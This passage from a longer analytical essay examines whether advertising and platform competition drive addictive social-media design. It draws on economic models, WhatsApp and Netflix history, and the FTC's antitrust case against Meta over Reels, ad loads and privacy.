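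The founders' aims probably mattered too. Firstpost reports that Jim Goetz, whose firm Sequoia invested in WhatsApp, attributed the app's simple design to the founders' wish to let people communicate "with no interference". They could afford to act on that wish. TechCentral's *WhatsApp founders hated ads* says they had only a few dozen staff and had not spent any of Sequoia's money. Different owners might have added a feed while charging the same 99 cents.

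Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014 makes the later years harder to interpret. WhatsApp dropped its fee in January 2016, which left it with neither subscriptions nor ads (Fortune, 2016). Later that year it began sharing data with Facebook (Griffin, 2016, *WhatsApp data sharing with Facebook*), so people's use of an app without ads could help an advertising business.

In 2017 WhatsApp added Status, a feature for disappearing photos and videos that resembles Instagram Stories. Meta did not put ads in it until 2025. It may have added Status to create a place for ads, or only to respond to Snapchat. The order of events fits both explanations.

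### Growth before revenue

Facebook agreed to pay $19 billion for WhatsApp, or about $42 per user. WhatsApp charged users 99 cents a year, so it would have taken more than 40 years to collect that much in fees. Mark Zuckerberg explained the price by saying that services that reach a billion users "are all incredibly valuable", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *WhatsApp has 900 million users, but does it have a business plan?* A young company can therefore profit from growth long before it has much revenue. Instagram showed likes from its launch in 2010, and Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012, the year before it introduced ads.

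Investors can also reward use at a company that charges for its product. Netflix wrote in a letter quoted by RetailWire that membership growth was "a strong indicator of our future potential" in its early days, when revenue was small. By 2017, analysts were asking how many hours a day members watched, which they saw as a measure of engagement like time spent on Facebook, according to Fortune (2017). Reed Hastings, then Netflix's chief executive, declined to give figures.

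Start-ups without ads are weaker evidence if investors value their users because they expect to show them ads later, since advertising can then influence the design years before the first ad appears. But pressure to grow does not have to produce addictive features. WhatsApp reached 450 million users by being cheap, fast and useful for talking to people who already had it.

### Necessary, sufficient or an amplifier

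Advertising is not necessary for engagement-maximizing design, since Netflix introduced autoplay without it. But Netflix shows professionally made series and films, so we cannot infer from its history whether a social network that charged for membership would rank posts by predicted comments and shares.

Advertising is also not sufficient to produce engagement design, because it favors longer use only when longer use brings in more revenue. Google's search engine shows many ads, but Google earns money mainly when people click on them, so it gains little from keeping someone on the results page for an hour.

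The evidence best fits the view that advertising strengthens an existing incentive to increase use. Subscription companies have a reason to increase use until it stops affecting renewals, recommendations or prices. An ad-funded company can keep earning from additional use beyond that point, as long as it has ads to show. The Netflix tests that raised viewing without a detectable effect on retention suggest that this difference matters, but nobody has measured how much more addictive the difference makes a product.

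In its *Q1 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), published in April, Netflix forecast that advertising would bring in about $3 billion of its roughly $51 billion in revenue, and announced a feed of vertical videos for its phone app. It also listed TikTok and Meta among its competitors and said it tracks the quality of viewing as well as the hours. Netflix might have added the feed to show more ads, to keep up with TikTok, or because it helps people find something to watch, so the example does not clearly show whether advertising or competition led to the feed.

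Competition also complicates the earlier period, when Netflix had no ads but still competed for people's time. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote during that period that good recommendations kept members from leaving for "an alternative entertainment option".

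## Economic models of competition for attention

Competition can restrain a platform, because unhappy users can leave for a rival. It can also push the platform towards addictive design, because the platform can gain by taking users' time from the rival, an effect called business stealing. In economists' models, which effect is stronger depends on how much time people have and whether they notice what a platform is doing to them.

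### Joining a platform and staying on it

In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) model competition for attention as a game. Each platform first chooses its addictiveness, *d*. A user sees these choices, decides which platforms to join, possibly several, and then divides their time among them. The platforms are free and earn more when the user stays longer. The user has limited time, and spending it on the platforms means giving up other activities.

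In Ichihashi and Kim's model, a more addictive platform is less worth joining, but each extra minute there is worth more to people who have joined. Habit can have both effects. Suppose someone gets used to spending half an hour a day on an app, and the first ten minutes of each session now only stop them from missing it. They get less out of a session of any given length, so joining is worth less to them. They are also further from having had enough, so they stay longer. Ichihashi and Kim assume that people foresee this when they decide whether to join but give in to it afterwards. They point out that the model does not fit people who can join and then use the app cautiously.

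Many features that increase use are not addictive in this sense. If a feature makes a platform both more worth joining and more worth using, competition leads platforms to offer more of it, and users benefit.

### One platform, then two

Ichihashi and Kim use a simple formula for one of their graphs, and it also works as a numerical example. With the numbers scaled up by 100, a user who spends *t* hours on a platform gets

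100 × (1 − *e*^(−(*t* − *d*))) points

and each hour costs them 50 points' worth of other things. In this formula *d* works like wasted time. If *d* is 0.1 hours, the user spends six minutes on the platform before getting anything out of it.

On a platform with no addictive features, the user would stop after 42 minutes, when another minute would leave them worse off. If they have only 36 minutes, a single platform gets all of their time without being addictive, so it sets *d* to zero, and the user ends up 15.1 points better off.

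If an identical rival enters and neither platform is addictive, the user spends 18 minutes on each and gains 21.8 points, because the early minutes on a platform are the most valuable. But each platform can do better by becoming slightly addictive. If one raises *d* to three minutes, the user still joins both, but spends 19.5 minutes on that platform and 16.5 on the other. The rival has the same incentive. In equilibrium, both raise *d* to 4.2 minutes, beyond which the user would drop one of them. Each platform still gets 18 minutes, so neither gains, and the user is left with 11.2 points, less than they got when there was only one platform.

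The table repeats the calculation for users with more time. Each cell gives the wasted minutes per platform and then the user's total gain.

| User's available time | One platform | Two rivals | Two platforms with one owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 minutes | 0 min, 15.1 points | 4.2 min, 11.2 points | 0 min, 21.8 points |
| 60 minutes | 18.4 min, 0 points | 9.8 min, 7.2 points | 0 min, 28.7 points |
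| 120 minutes | 18.4 min, 0 points | 18.4 min, 0 points | 18.4 min, 0 points |

If the user has an hour available, a single platform gains from being addictive, because it can increase the user's time on it from 42 minutes to 60. It makes itself more addictive until the user is barely willing to join. Two rivals can't go that far, since the user could drop one and spend longer on the other. In this example, one platform is better for users with less than about 49 minutes, and two rivals are better for users with between about 49 minutes and two hours. Beyond two hours, the user has enough time for both platforms, so they no longer compete for it, and each acts like a monopolist.

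A second platform adds choice as well as competition, and the last column separates the two effects. An owner of both platforms gains nothing by moving the user's time from one to the other, so if the user already spends all of their time on the two platforms, the owner has no reason to make either one addictive.

In the example, common ownership is never worse for users than rivalry, partly because the user gives up the same amount for every hour spent on a platform. In an earlier draft of *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2021) also analysed a case in which the user gives up more for each extra hour than for the last. In that case, competition among many platforms benefits users who have enough time. Mergers can also harm users in the model. If all but one of several platforms merge and offer their services only as a bundle, the merged company becomes more addictive.

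The zeros in the table also depend on an assumption that favors the monopolist. A monopolist that already has all 36 minutes earns the same whether *d* is zero or slightly higher, and Ichihashi and Kim assume that it picks the level that is best for the user. They don't need this assumption if addictive features cost money to build. If the features are expensive enough, rivals build more of them than a common owner would, however much time users have, because each rival's gain comes partly from the other. The platforms would then all earn more if they could agree to limit them. People who blame competition often have this kind of arms race in mind.

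It requires people to use more than one platform, though. If each user could join only one, they would choose the least addictive, and the rivals would all set *d* to zero.

The model also implies that limiting users' time can leave them better off. When two platforms compete for a user, cutting the user's time from 60 minutes to 36 raises their gain from 7.2 points to 11.2, because the platforms become less addictive. But the limit has to apply to everyone, because one person's limit has almost no effect on how the platforms design their products. The benefit from better design therefore gives nobody a reason to set a limit alone.

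### When platforms can charge

If the two platforms charge for access and earn nothing from time, they set *d* to zero, because they can charge more for a less addictive service. Each one charges what the user would lose by dropping it. For the user with 36 minutes, that is 6.7 points per platform. This leaves the user with 8.4 of the 21.8 points, less than the 11.2 points from the free, addictive versions.

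So users can be worse off with the better product. Extra minutes are worth more on an addictive platform, so a user who drops one such platform gains more from spending that time on the other. This makes leaving easier, and each platform has to make users better off to keep them. Ichihashi and Kim prove that users in this model are always better off with free platforms if there are at least two of them and spending time on them has no drawback except that time is limited.

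They put this caveat in the abstract of the 2021 draft, writing that consumers "may be better off when services are free but monetize attention". In the 2022 version, they kept the caveat in the body of the paper, but the abstract mentions only that charging can reduce addictiveness. Anyone who reads only the later abstract could easily overestimate how strongly the model supports subscriptions.

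The caveat depends on users knowing how addictive a platform is when they join. The 2021 draft includes users who see only part of that addictiveness. If the user with 36 minutes sees only half of it, each rival doubles *d* to 8.3 minutes, and the user is slightly worse off than if they had joined neither platform. They would be better off with the paid versions.

The comparison also shares a weakness with Bhargava's model, because its paid platforms don't depend on renewals. Netflix, which Ichihashi and Kim give as an example, does depend on them, and a model that included renewals might not produce a *d* of zero.

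### A dominant platform and users who ignore the harm

Ichihashi and Kim's platforms are identical. In *Addictive Platform Design* (April 2026), Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues model a leader and a weaker rival. Each chooses *h*, the share of its feed that is harmful content, meaning content that keeps people on the platform longer but makes them worse off. Careful users take the harm into account when choosing a platform. Naive users ignore it, so a more harmful feed looks at least as good to them as a less harmful one. In the main version of the model, each user joins only one platform.

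Both platforms face the same trade-off. More harmful content increases the time that users spend, but too much of it drives the careful ones away. In one of the paper's numerical examples, everyone who joins the leader spends 2(3 + *h*) units of time there, and the true benefit of joining is

(3 + *h*)² + 1 − 21*h*

Naive users leave out 20*h* of the harm.

Suppose 10% of users are careful. If the leader shows only harmful content, it loses those users but gets 8 units of time from each of the other 90%, an average of 7.2 across all users. To earn as much while keeping everyone, it needs each user to spend 7.2 units, which requires a feed that is 60% harmful. At that level, joining is worth 1.36 to each user.

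Without a rival, the leader would show 70% harmful content, the most that careful users will tolerate. A rival that could offer users a benefit of 1.2 with a feed free of harmful content forces the leader down to 61%, and one that could offer 1.3 forces it down to 60%. But if the rival could offer more than 1.36, the leader would have to go below 60% to be sure of keeping careful users, and it earns more by risking their departure and sometimes showing only harmful content. The rival's careful users then have a worse alternative, so the rival can show more harmful content too. The average share of harmful content jumps on both platforms.

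Banchio and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any given set of users and platforms, users are better off in an outcome where everyone stays with the leader than in one where some leave. To keep everyone, the leader has to match what the rival could offer. Once the careful users have left, the leader has only naive users to please, and they don't object to a harmful feed.

The effect of competition depends on how many users are careful. If only 5% are, the leader in this example shows 100% harmful content with or without a rival. If 20% are, competition from a fairly strong rival, which could offer a benefit of 3.25, lowers the leader's share of harmful content from 70% to 46%. Competition increases harmful content when the share of careful users is between these levels, where the leader would hold back if it were alone but gives up on careful users when it has to compete for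 them. Harmful content can disappear if the platforms are equally good and enough users are careful.

Banchio and colleagues suggest that competition between X and newer services such as Threads and Bluesky may fit their model, with people more sensitive to harmful content leaving X and X catering to those who remain. They also suggest that Instagram and TikTok, which have many young users, may be in the range where a stronger rival does not help. They call these cases illustrative, and the numbers in their examples are invented, so nobody knows which range a real platform is in.

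The model also has only one rival. Careful users who move to it get no benefit, because they have nowhere else to go and the rival exploits this fully. They would presumably do much better if two clean services competed for them. This would not help the naive users, who would still be on the leader's platform with the worst feed.

### When an addictive rival leads to fewer ads

A platform can also respond to a rival by giving up revenue. In *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*, Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) model an app that can either earn more today or build the user's interest so they come back more often. The app can't influence anyone who isn't using it, so it matters how easily people return after a day away.

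In their example, a moderately interested user opens Instagram on 60% of days and a highly interested one on 90%. Moving a user to the higher level costs Instagram six days' ordinary revenue upfront. With future revenue discounted by 5% a day, a moderately interested user is worth 12.4 days of ordinary revenue and a highly interested one is worth 12.1 after subtracting that cost, so Instagram leaves the user at the moderate level.

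Now suppose rival apps become more addictive, so that anyone who skips a day of Instagram is half as likely to return the next day. Both kinds of user become worth less to Instagram, but the moderately interested user's value falls more because they skip days more often.

| | Moderate interest | High interest, after the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rivals | 12.4 | 12.1 |
| More addictive rivals | 9.4 | 10.7 |

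Instagram now makes the investment, which Calvano and colleagues interpret as showing fewer ads. Instagram earns less than before, but people use it on more than 80% of days instead of 60%.

Competition that lowers ad loads may not benefit users as ordinary price competition does, even though ad load is often treated as the price of a free platform. Calvano and colleagues describe the highly interested user as "addicted to Instagram", and their model doesn't distinguish between raising interest by removing ads and raising it with content that is harder to put down. A regulator who saw ad loads fall after a rival became more popular could easily conclude that competition was working, when people were using both apps more than they wanted to.

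### The case that competition protects users

*Addictive Technology and Its Implications for Antitrust Enforcement*, by a psychiatrist, an economist and a law professor (Rosenquist, Scott Morton and Weinstein, 2022), argues that social media has too little competition. A company with market power would normally raise its price, but a free platform can lower its quality instead, and the paper counts addictive design as a form of low quality. Users who learn about the risks have few other platforms to switch to, so a dominant company loses little by ignoring their concerns.

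They expect a competitive market to offer safer products. A platform could advertise that it was less addictive, publish measurements to prove it and appeal to the parents of young users. Independent reviewers could rate platforms on safety, much as *Consumer Reports* rates washing machines. People who didn't think they were at risk might still hear about the safer service, because its owner would have a reason to explain its advantages.

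This argument is a strong objection to the models above. Ichihashi and Kim's model has a single representative user, so it has no room for a company that serves people who particularly want a calmer product. Banchio and colleagues' model includes such people, but only one rival to serve them. Neither model includes companies that invent safety features or teach users about harm, which may be the main benefit of having more companies. The hour-long row of the first table also supports Rosenquist and colleagues, since the lone platform there is almost twice as addictive as the two rivals and leaves the user with no net benefit.

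Rosenquist and colleagues concede much of their opponents' case. A company with a less addictive product would probably sell fewer ads. If it charged a subscription instead, it would seem to be asking people to pay for something they could get free elsewhere. Users can't easily see how addictive a platform is, so companies compete on how good it appears to be. If most people can't tell the difference, new entrants have as much reason to copy the addictive product as to improve on it. Rosenquist and colleagues offer little evidence that safer services would attract many users, and their claim about competition is a prediction from general economic theory.

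Rosenquist and colleagues' criticism of how courts measure harm is more convincing. Courts often treat higher output as a sign that consumers are better off, because people usually buy more of something when it gets cheaper or better. If two video apps merged and their users then watched 10% more, the companies could present this as a benefit. Rosenquist and colleagues compare this to counting more OxyContin use by people already addicted as a gain for them. The formal models support the criticism. In the 2021 draft, once a market of fixed size has at least two platforms, adding more platforms reduces the time people spend and leaves them better off.

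### Staying because others do

All of this assumes that people can leave a platform that treats them badly and be no worse off than if it had never existed. That may not be true of social networks. Banchio and colleagues cite 2025 research by Bursztyn and co-authors on users who suffer when they are off a platform that others are on, an effect often called fear of missing out.

A hypothetical case shows how this becomes a trap. Suppose that when everyone in a school uses a platform, each student is 3 points worse off than if nobody used it, but a student who is the only one without it is 5 points worse off. Once everyone is on it, each student prefers to stay, because leaving alone would make them another 2 points worse off. This is true even if they all dislike the platform, understand what it does to them and have perfect self-control.

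This differs from addiction and calls for different remedies. In Akerlof, Holden and Thornton's model of "bad networks", a small charge for using the platform may achieve nothing once the network exists, because one person's departure barely changes everyone else's situation. UNSW BusinessThink reports their conclusion that breaking up the network may take a very high tax or an outright ban. A ban for one age group can work by removing the early users who draw in the rest.

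A trap also lets a platform be more addictive. In the first example, the single platform wasted 18.4 minutes of the time of a user with two hours, because any more would have made them stay away. If the user loses 5 points by staying away, the platform can waste 24.4 minutes, and they spend 66 minutes there instead of 60. They end up 5 points worse off than if the platform did not exist.

A new rival doesn't necessarily help. Even if its feed is much better, someone who moves there alone still misses what their friends are doing on the old platform. They could join both, but then the two platforms compete for the same limited time, which encourages addictive design in Ichihashi and Kim's model. One measure that Banchio and colleagues discuss is letting people on different services follow and message each other, which would make it easier to leave. But in their model, making the rival more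 attractive can backfire if too few users are careful.

### Which model fits

If a platform's extra minutes come mostly from rival apps, business stealing is likely to dominate. If they come from sleep or work, a monopolist also gains a lot from addictive design, and a rival is more likely to restrain it. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, about half the time people saved by setting limits went to other apps on the same phone, so neither extreme is realistic.

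Whether a feature deters people from joining also matters. In most of these models, a platform restrains itself only because it fears that people will stay away. A feed full of abuse could plausibly deter people, since they hear about it from friends and the news. Autoplay is much less likely to do so, because few people would think about it before installing an app. With features like autoplay, even well-informed users may behave like the naive ones, and adding more rivals would do little to protect them.

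These conditions vary between products. Short-video apps are easy to install and people can watch strangers' videos on several of them, so they come fairly close to Ichihashi and Kim's model. A network that people use to keep up with their friends is closer to a trap, and its owner may lose few users to a rival with a better design. Instagram is now both a video app and a friend network, so it is hard to predict how more competition would affect it.

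The models make conflicting predictions about what happens when a strong rival enters or leaves the market. If business stealing dominates, a platform should become more addictive when the rival enters and have less reason to be addictive when it leaves. If Rosenquist and colleagues are right, the platform should treat its users better when the rival gives them an alternative and worse when that alternative disappears.

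## What platforms did when rivals gained or lost users

If competition originally caused the disputed features, they should have appeared when platforms were fighting hard for users, but the dates only partly fit this.

### When the features arrived

| Date | What happened | Competition at the time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | Facebook launches its News Feed | MySpace is far larger |
| February 2009 | Facebook adds the like button | MySpace still has more American visitors |
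| June 2009 | Apple lets outside apps send push notifications to iPhones | Facebook has just caught up with MySpace in the US |
| October 2009 | Facebook makes a ranked feed the default | MySpace is shrinking and Twitter is growing |
| 2013 | Facebook and Instagram start playing videos automatically | Facebook owns Instagram; Snapchat and Twitter's Vine are growing |
| 2015 | YouTube turns autoplay on by default | YouTube leads in online video |
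| 2016 | Instagram and Twitter replace chronological feeds with ranked ones | Snapchat is popular with teenagers |
| 2018 | TikTok launches in the US | Meta and YouTube are far larger |

Endless scrolling is harder to date. The designer Aza Raskin created an early version in 2006 at a small software company, and it had spread to Facebook and Twitter by the early 2010s.

Facebook built its feed and like button while it was the challenger. The *Federal Trade Commission's Post-Trial Findings of Fact* (2025), a filing by the US competition regulator (FTC) in its antitrust case against Meta, attributes the News Feed to Facebook's rivalry with MySpace. But the FTC also argues that Meta has had a monopoly since at least 2011. If that is right, autoplay and Instagram's ranked feed arrived when Meta faced little competition.

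All of these features predate TikTok's American launch, so TikTok cannot have been their original cause. But Facebook always had some rivals, so the dates can't show what a company without rivals would have built.

There is better evidence that rivals speed up the spread of a feature. Snapchat introduced Stories, posts that disappear after a day, in 2013. Meta tried and failed to buy Snapchat's owner for $6 billion, then added its own Stories to Instagram in 2016. After TikTok became popular, Meta, YouTube and Snapchat built short-video feeds that closely resembled TikTok's.

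The FTC treats the News Feed and Stories as benefits of competition, along with the privacy features Facebook added in 2011 in response to Google+, Google's short-lived social network. Critics of engagement-maximizing design would agree about the privacy features but consider the News Feed harmful. Showing that a rival prompted a feature therefore doesn't settle whether competition helped or hurt users.

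### How Meta answered TikTok

Reels, Meta's feed of short videos recommended by software, is the best-documented response to a rival. The details come from the *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in which Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided the FTC's case against Meta.

By 2021, Meta estimated that TikTok was reducing active users' time on Facebook by 4–7%, and by 17–26% among Facebook users who had downloaded TikTok. Meta added Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. It spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024 and expected to spend about $4.5 billion in 2025. It also gave up revenue, because Reels carried fewer ads than the feeds it displaced. TikTok estimated this would cost Meta 6% of its advertising revenue in 2022.

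Meta tested the effect of Reels by withholding it from a control group on Instagram. People who had Reels spent 48% more time on the app, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. A similar test on Facebook had similar results. By January 2025, Americans spent 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at content from friends.

Meta might have built Reels even without TikTok. Boasberg lists other reasons for the shift to video, including faster mobile data, better recommendation software, outdated friend lists and a decline in public posting. Any ad-funded company would also want a feature that raised time spent by 48%. With that much more time, Instagram could show almost a third fewer ads per minute and still show as many in total.

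But the experiment does not show where the extra time came from. If much of it came from TikTok, a company that owned both apps would have gained far less from Reels. I think Meta would probably have moved toward recommended video eventually, since its own tests favored it so strongly. TikTok made the move urgent and gave Meta a design to copy.

### Where people went when an app became costly or unavailable

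The FTC sued Meta in December 2020, claiming that it had protected a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family, by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. The FTC counted only Snapchat and a small app called MeWe as Meta's competitors in this market. Meta said it also competed with TikTok and YouTube.

To define a market, courts often ask whether one company that controlled a group of products could profitably raise their price by about 5%. Facebook and Instagram are free, so Boasberg asked whether their owner could profitably make them about 5% worse. If too many people would respond by spending time on TikTok instead, TikTok belongs in the market.

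Nobody had run that test, but Boasberg thought the best evidence available was an experiment by the economist John List, Meta's expert witness. List recruited 6,000 people and tracked their phone use for four weeks. For the next four weeks, he paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from their time on Facebook or Instagram, while a control group received a fixed weekly payment. Those paid to cut back spent about two-thirds less time on the app.

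Popular apps would have gained some of that time anyway, so List divided each app's share of the freed time by its earlier share of phone use. Among people paid to use Instagram less, the ratio for TikTok was 2.7, so someone who had spent 10% of their phone time on TikTok would give it 27% of the time they took from Instagram. The ratios for YouTube, Facebook and Snapchat were 2.5, 2.4 and 2.1. Among people paid to use Facebook less, Instagram had the highest ratio, 4, followed by TikTok at 2.7.

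The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia also considered four occasions when an app became unavailable:

| Event | What people did |
|---|---|
| YouTube went down for 90 minutes in 2018 | Spent 7% more time on Facebook |
| India banned TikTok in 2020 | Were spending over 60% more time on Facebook and 150% more on Instagram nine months later |
| Meta's apps went down for several hours in October 2021 | Turned most to TikTok, then YouTube; Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok |
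| TikTok went offline in the US for about half a day in January 2025 | Spent 58% or 72% more time on Instagram and 10% or 12% more on Facebook, depending on the measure |

For India, List compared the increases with a weighted average of other countries that had followed a similar pattern before the ban. Time on Facebook did not change in the comparison group, and time on Instagram rose by about 25%. However, Instagram launched Reels in India within two weeks of the ban, which may account for some of the increase.

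The FTC objected that these were poor tests of how users would respond to a small drop in quality. An outage removes an app completely, and it ends before people can persuade their friends to move elsewhere. List's participants knew that their payments would stop after a few weeks. The FTC also warned of the "Cellophane fallacy", named after an antitrust case. A monopolist raises its price until customers start to look elsewhere, so even poor substitutes can seem like close competitors. The FTC also pointed out that when people spent less time on Facebook or Instagram, the largest share of that time went to no other online service.

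Boasberg accepted that none of the evidence was a direct test but found it consistent. He also thought the Cellophane fallacy mattered little, since the FTC's main example of a monopoly price was too many ads, and removing every ad raised time on Facebook by only 7%. He ruled for Meta on November 18, 2025 (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Key Excerpts*). With TikTok and YouTube in the market, Meta had about 30% of users' time. Without YouTube, the FTC's expert put Meta's share at 54%, down from an estimated 58% in 2022.

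The ruling covers Meta's position at the time of the trial, so Boasberg did not decide whether Meta had a monopoly when it introduced autoplay or began ranking Instagram's feed. In October 2026, the FTC was pressing an appeals court to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) reports that Meta, in defending the ruling, again emphasized how few of the posts in its feeds now come from friends.

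### How much time came from rivals

The economic models of competition depend less on whether TikTok belongs in a legal market than on how much of the time users spend on a platform would otherwise go to other apps. *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes List's experiment in more detail. List co-wrote the paper, and he and his co-authors all worked for Meta on the case, although Meta did not fund the paper.

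When people cut back on Facebook, 39% of the time they freed up went to activities away from the phone, only 6% went to Instagram and Snapchat, and 55% went to other apps. Games gained more than any other category. When people cut back on Instagram, 29% of the time went offline, 16% went to Facebook and Snapchat, and 55% went to other apps, with YouTube gaining the most.

Goodman and colleagues explain this with a theory of how people use time. An activity tends to gain more time when it already takes up much of a person's day, and when it requires mainly time rather than money, because someone with a free hour has more reason to spend it on something slow and cheap. Two products can therefore compete even if people use them for very different things. For example, someone who closes Facebook may play Candy Crush, even though the game doesn't help them keep in touch with relatives.

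A much smaller independent experiment by the economist Guy Aridor points the same way. Aridor blocked either Instagram or YouTube for a week on the phones of students chosen at random from a sample of 366. Goodman and colleagues report that his estimates are noisy but suggest that much of the freed time went to Facebook and offline activities.

These results are consistent with both motives in the models, because much of the time went to other apps and a good deal went to offline activities. But the experiments measure where time goes when people leave an app, which may differ from where the extra time comes from when an app adds autoplay or a better feed. If autoplay mostly keeps people up at night, more of that extra time comes from sleep than these averages suggest.

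### Substitution is not proof of harm

List's experiment changed what it cost people to use Facebook or Instagram, but not the apps themselves. The outages were too short for any company to redesign its product. This evidence shows that people move between platforms, which must be true for competition to influence design much, but it does not show that competition made any design more addictive.

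The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia did not need to decide that question, because the FTC's complaint about quality was that Meta showed too many ads, neglected posts from friends and protected privacy poorly. Judge Boasberg found that the apps had improved over time and thought it impossible to believe that users would prefer the versions from a decade earlier. He acknowledged that the apps might still be worse than they would have been with more competition, but said this was hard to prove directly.

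Boasberg's reasoning depends heavily on treating use as a measure of what people want. Surveys showed that users wanted more posts from friends, so Facebook tested showing some people 20% more and others 20% fewer. Time spent barely changed in either case. Boasberg contrasted this with the large effect of Reels and concluded that Meta was giving customers what they wanted.

The friend experiment can also be read as showing that Facebook could give users more of the friend posts they say they want without reducing the time they spend on the platform. A company that judged the change only by time spent would see no benefit. The experiment does not show which group was happier. Boasberg had a separate reason to doubt that Meta was hiding friends' posts, because internal research found that people were posting less and Instagram was running out of such posts to show.

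The same problem affects the claim that Reels was an improvement. Allcott and colleagues found that users have self-control problems, so a 48% increase in time could include both time people are glad they spent watching videos and time they regret. Goodman and colleagues face this difficulty too. They estimate that Facebook is worth $3.40 a day to the average user, after subtracting $0.70 for the annoyance of ads, and they infer the value from how much people reduce their use when paid. Someone who struggles to put the phone down may also turn down the money, which would make the app look more valuable than it is.

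The FTC also objected in *Plaintiff Federal Trade Commission's Post-Trial Reply and Opposition Memorandum* (2025) that smartphones greatly increased demand for all kinds of online services, so use of Facebook and Instagram could have grown even if Meta had made them worse. It argued that monopolists also add features and spend money on research, so new features do not prove that competition is working.

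The FTC and Boasberg disagreed in a similar way about what the Cambridge Analytica scandal showed. In 2018 the public learned that a consulting firm had improperly obtained Facebook users' data. Users' opinion of Facebook fell by a record amount, but their use of it hardly changed. The FTC took this as a sign that they had no alternative. Boasberg thought that the surveys mostly reflected news coverage and were weak evidence about the product. Habit could also explain why people kept using Facebook while thinking worse of it.

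### Whether rivals keep ad loads down

Ad load is easier to measure than harm, and the FTC treated it as what users accept in exchange for a free app. According to the FTC, Meta more than tripled the ad load on Facebook's main feed between 2014 and January 2025. That period includes the years when TikTok was growing fastest, so strong competition did not stop Meta from showing more ads.

Meta said its ads had become more relevant and therefore less annoying, and Boasberg agreed. The FTC replied that a company facing more competition would have let users benefit from the better ads instead of showing them more ads.

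The low ad load on Reels probably owes more to its being new than to competition from TikTok, so it supports the FTC less than it first seems to. Reels competes directly with TikTok and carries fewer ads than the main feeds, but Meta usually shows few ads on a new feature until people are used to it. It did this with its mobile app and with Stories, and it has already started to raise the ad load on Reels. Facebook's new Friends tab also launched with no ads, even though it shows only posts from friends, which is where the FTC believed Meta faced the least competition.

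The FTC's best evidence comes from inside Meta. In 2018 Zuckerberg thought Instagram's lower ad load was drawing people away from Facebook. Meta then raised Instagram's ad load, which helped slow Instagram's growth and allowed a small cut in Facebook's ads. Kevin Systrom, Instagram's co-founder, called this "a terrible tradeoff". An independent Instagram would have benefited from taking those users from Facebook, so it would have had a good reason to keep its ad load low.

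Goodman and colleagues doubt that separating Instagram from Facebook now would reduce ads. An independent Instagram would worry more about losing users to Facebook, which would push it to show fewer ads. But when Meta shows fewer ads on Instagram, some advertisers move to Facebook and raise ad prices there. A separate Instagram would not gain from those higher prices, so it would have less reason to limit its ads.

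They could not measure how readily advertisers switch between Facebook and Instagram. If advertisers switch in proportion to each platform's market share, their model predicts that a breakup would raise the ad load by 3.7% on Facebook and 9.8% on Instagram. If advertisers do not switch at all, it predicts that users would gain almost nothing. The FTC argued that the result of List's trial version of the model changed once it allowed for the strong competition for advertisers that Meta itself claimed, and that it then showed that combining the two apps had raised ad loads significantly.

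Competition could lower ad loads considerably without much changing how long people scroll. Goodman and colleagues estimate that 10% more ads reduces time on Facebook by about 0.9% and on Instagram by about 0.4%. People were also very reluctant to pay to avoid ads. When Meta offered ad-free versions in Europe for €5.99 a month on the web or €7.99 in the apps, fewer than 0.01% of users subscribed.

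### Privacy after rivals faded

Dina Srinivasan, an antitrust scholar and former advertising executive, makes the strongest historical case that weak competition hurt Facebook's users. In *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (2019), she argues that Facebook won users from MySpace partly by promising more privacy. Early members needed a university email address, and Facebook said it would not use cookies to collect private information.

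In 2007 Facebook introduced Beacon, which showed users' friends what those users had bought or done on other websites. Users objected, and Facebook soon let them turn it off and later closed it. From 2010, like buttons on other websites let Facebook see which pages its users visited. The company denied that it used the buttons to track people for advertising, but in 2014 it announced that it would use browsing data from other sites to target ads. By then MySpace had collapsed and Google+ had failed to become a serious rival. Srinivasan argues that Facebook had gained monopoly power, because it could impose in 2014 what users had resisted in 2007.

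The FTC's account of Google+ fits her argument, since Facebook improved its privacy controls when that rival appeared. MediaPost's *Meta Users Press Appeals Court To Reinstate Monopoly Claims* (2026) describes an ongoing lawsuit along similar lines, in which users say that Facebook's monopoly allowed it to take their data without paying for it.

But other things changed between 2007 and 2014. Facebook became a public company and came under pressure to earn more from advertising, and tracking across websites became common even among publishers with many competitors. Beacon also announced people's purchases to their friends, which was much more visible than using their browsing history to choose ads. Users might have objected less in 2014 even with another network to switch to.

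Loss of privacy and excessive use are different harms, but they are linked because data about users makes ads more valuable, which raises what a platform earns from each extra minute of use. If weak competition let Facebook collect more data, it also strengthened the advertising motive to keep people on the app.

### What rivalry changed

India's ban on TikTok is the closest available test of what a platform does when a strong rival disappears. If business stealing had been the main reason for addictive design, Meta might have made less effort to hook users after the ban. Instead it launched Reels there almost immediately, and YouTube introduced Shorts in India a few months later. The ban had left a huge number of people who liked short videos without TikTok, and the remaining platforms competed for them. Meta also offers much the same apps everywhere, so losing a rival in one country gave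 it little reason to change their design. The ban is therefore better evidence of who gains users when a rival leaves than of how a secure monopolist would treat its users.

Competition had its clearest effect on format. Meta's apps moved from friends' posts to strangers' videos largely because TikTok was taking their users, and competition probably also made that change happen years sooner. The evidence that competition lowers ad loads is mixed, and other evidence suggests that users can lose privacy when rivals disappear.

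It is still unknown whether the response to TikTok left people worse off, but Meta could have found out. It had already withheld Reels from a random group of users. If it had asked users with and without Reels how often they stayed on longer than they meant to, or lost sleep, it could have estimated how much of the extra 48% was unwanted. The results disclosed at trial cover only how much people used the app.

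## How metrics and experiments select features

Meta judged Reels by how much people used its apps, and most platforms judge new features in a similar way. A company that relies on usage metrics could end up with harmful features even if nobody there wanted them.

### From the company's goal to the ranking formula

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform can pursue a number:

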